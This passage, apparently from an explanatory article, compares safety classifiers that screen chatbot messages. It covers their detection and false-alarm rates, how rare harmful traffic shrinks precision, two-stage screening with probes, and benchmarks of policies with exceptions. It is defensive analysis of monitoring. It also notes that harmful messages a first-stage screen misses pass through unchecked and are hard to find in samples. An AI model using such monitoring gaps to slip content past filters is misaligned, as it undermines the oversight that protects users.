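| Qwen3Guard 0.6B, strict | 92.7% | 0.7% | 0.19 | 92.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | 94.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 | 90.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (closed) | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 | 95.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (closed) | 74.0% | 0.0% | not measured | 91.3% |

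Qwen3Guard 8B does at least as well as the closed models, but in loose mode it would catch only 82.3% of the harmful prompts, so much of its lead depends on how strictly it classifies them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's result may also depend on its strictness, because all the general-purpose models received the same short instruction rather than a detailed policy. The test also uses a fixed list of harms, so it doesn't measure gpt-oss-safeguard's main advantage, which is its ability to follow a new policy.

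Qwen3Guard ran on a fast graphics card with no network delay, while the closed models' times include that delay. Among models that all ran as online services, Waibl and colleagues still found the specialised ones about three times as fast as the others.

A classifier that raises no false alarms on 300 harmless prompts could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 1.3%. Waibl and colleagues also left out borderline messages, on which a classifier is most likely to make mistakes.

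### Ten false alarms for every real one

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but nearly all messages are harmless. Suppose a service receives one million messages a day and 0.1% of them are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others produces these results:

| | Messages | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1,000 | 950 | 50 |
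| Harmless | 999,000 | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged messages, or 8.7%, are harmful. If the service blocks every flagged message, it blocks more than ten harmless messages for each harmful one. Raising detection from 95% to 99% would catch 40 more harmful messages a day, while lowering the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would flag about 9,000 fewer harmless ones.

Published F1 scores don't show this problem because harmful messages make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. This classifier would have an F1 score of 97% on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, but only 16% on the service's own traffic.

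Catching 95% at a 1% false-alarm rate is also optimistic for harder material. *ExpGuard* (2026) tested older guards on questions about finance, medicine and law. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 35.5% of the harmful prompts at the same false-alarm rate.

Writing out its reasoning does not necessarily help a safety classifier. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) trained the same 1B model twice on the same examples, once to reason before its verdict and once to give only the verdict. The average F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. When Na had a reasoning guard write its reasoning again, the verdict changed for only 5% of messages, so the reasoning mostly seems to justify a verdict the model has already reached.

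Na also compared a reasoning guard with LeanGuard, a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier that gives no reasons. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful messages, while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%. The reasoning guard scored nearly every message close to 0 or 1, which left few intermediate scores to use as a threshold. The two models differ in design as well as in reasoning, so the gap may have more than one cause.

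### Two-stage screening

One way to reduce false alarms is to let a small model screen everything and have a larger one review only what it flags. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of one check by the small and the large model, and *f* is the share of messages that the small model flags, then

average cost per message = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

By a rough calculation from Waibl and colleagues' measurements, checking one million prompts costs about $4 with Qwen3Guard 8B, if the graphics card processes many at once, and about $490 with GPT-5.2. In the example, GPT-5.2 would review 10,940 messages for about $5, so using both models would cost about $10 a day, compared with $490 for GPT-5.2 alone. If the small model had to process prompts one at a time, its cost would rise to $129. Most users would wait only for the small model.

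Suppose the larger model confirms 95% of the real alarms and dismisses 90% of the false ones. About 900 real and 1,000 false alarms remain, so nearly half are now real. The larger model's accuracy on ordinary messages is a poor guide to how many false alarms it will dismiss, because every false alarm is a message that the first model has already misclassified.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this for information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version, the first model checked every message, using about a third as much compute per check as the second, and passed on about 10% of traffic. Together, the two models therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute the second would have needed to check everything, and the first model accounted for 77% of that.

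Because the first stage used most of the computation, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the model in that stage with a probe. A probe is a simple formula that calculates a risk score from numbers the chat model has already computed while reading and writing, so it adds almost no computation. The resulting system needed less than a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier and flagged 0.05% of messages in real traffic. A probe needs access to the chat model's internal states, so an organisation can add one to an open-weight model but not to a closed one.

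*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a variant with two thresholds. The probe decides the clear cases at both ends of its scale, and a language model reviews only those in between.

In two-stage screening, the second model can't catch harmful messages that the first one misses. In the example, 50 get through each day however accurate the second model is. An operator can lower the first model's threshold so that it flags more. If it flagged 10% of messages, the daily cost would be about $54, still far below $490. OpenAI likewise uses small classifiers that flag too much rather than too little, and a larger reasoning model then reviews what they flag.

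It is also hard to measure how much the first stage misses. About one in 20,000 of the messages it lets through is harmful, so a team that read a random sample of 10,000 would probably find one or none. Reading messages that scored just below the threshold should turn up more, but would miss harmful messages that scored far below it.

### Policies with exceptions and conditions

Many rules need only one judgement, such as whether a message contains a threat. Other rules depend on each other. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, give an example in which a chatbot advises someone on using a named person's social media posts:

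- The basic rule requires the chatbot to say that its advice is general information and not legal advice.
- An exception waives this rule if the user is under pressure from a deadline, but the chatbot must then tell the user to stop collecting data until a lawyer approves.
- A further condition requires written consent if the user wants to include location data for research.

A model judging the conversation must determine which of these circumstances apply before it can identify which rules the chatbot broke. A new fact can also reverse the verdict, whereas in the Prolog proofs of the deduction tests, adding a fact never made a provable statement unprovable.

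*SafePyramid* has 1,000 conversations, each with three policies. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third expresses a similar policy in invented terms that the model has to learn from the text. The table shows how often each model named exactly the rules that the chatbot broke.

| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
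|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (closed) | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 (1,000B, open-weight) | 50.4% | 29.6% | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 36.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The gap is moderate for independent rules and very large once rules interact. Exact matching exaggerates it somewhat because, if errors were independent, judging each of 29 rules with about 96% accuracy would produce GPT-5.5's score of 35.3%, while about 88% accuracy would produce the 20B model's 2.3%. Language models, including earlier versions of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the policies and set the reference answers, which may favour their successors. But Kimi K2.6 did nearly as well without that advantage.

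More reasoning helped GPT-5.5 very little on independent rules, but it raised a more lenient score by 5.5 points on exceptions and conditions and by 14.5 points on invented terms. This fits Na's prediction that reasoning would be worthwhile for policies that take several steps to apply.

Much of the small models' difficulty is in finding the relevant rules. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied the exceptions and conditions that affected it, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b rose from 2.3% to 28.4% on the second type of policy, and the 120B version rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. GPT-5.5 reached 51.5% this way. The method takes about 29 checks per conversation, which is too many for every message but may be practical for the few that a first stage selects. Two small guard models, the 8B FlexGuard and DynaGuard, still scored only 6.2% and 0.0% with this method.

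A small model can do better on simpler custom policies. In *AdaGuard* (2026), an 8B guard that accepts written policies was more accurate than GPT-5.2 on the developers' own test. GPT-5.2 caught 93.8% of violations, compared with the guard's 82.2%, but also raised many false alarms. But GPT-5.2 did better on DynaBench, an outside test with rules such as "Never use emojis".

A policy's exceptions also affect what the first stage should flag. A small model that cannot determine when the policy requires consent may classify a message about location data as harmless. If it flags only apparent violations, that message will never reach the larger model. It is safer for the small model to flag every message about location data and for the larger model to apply the exceptions and conditions. OpenAI takes this approach for biology and self-harm.
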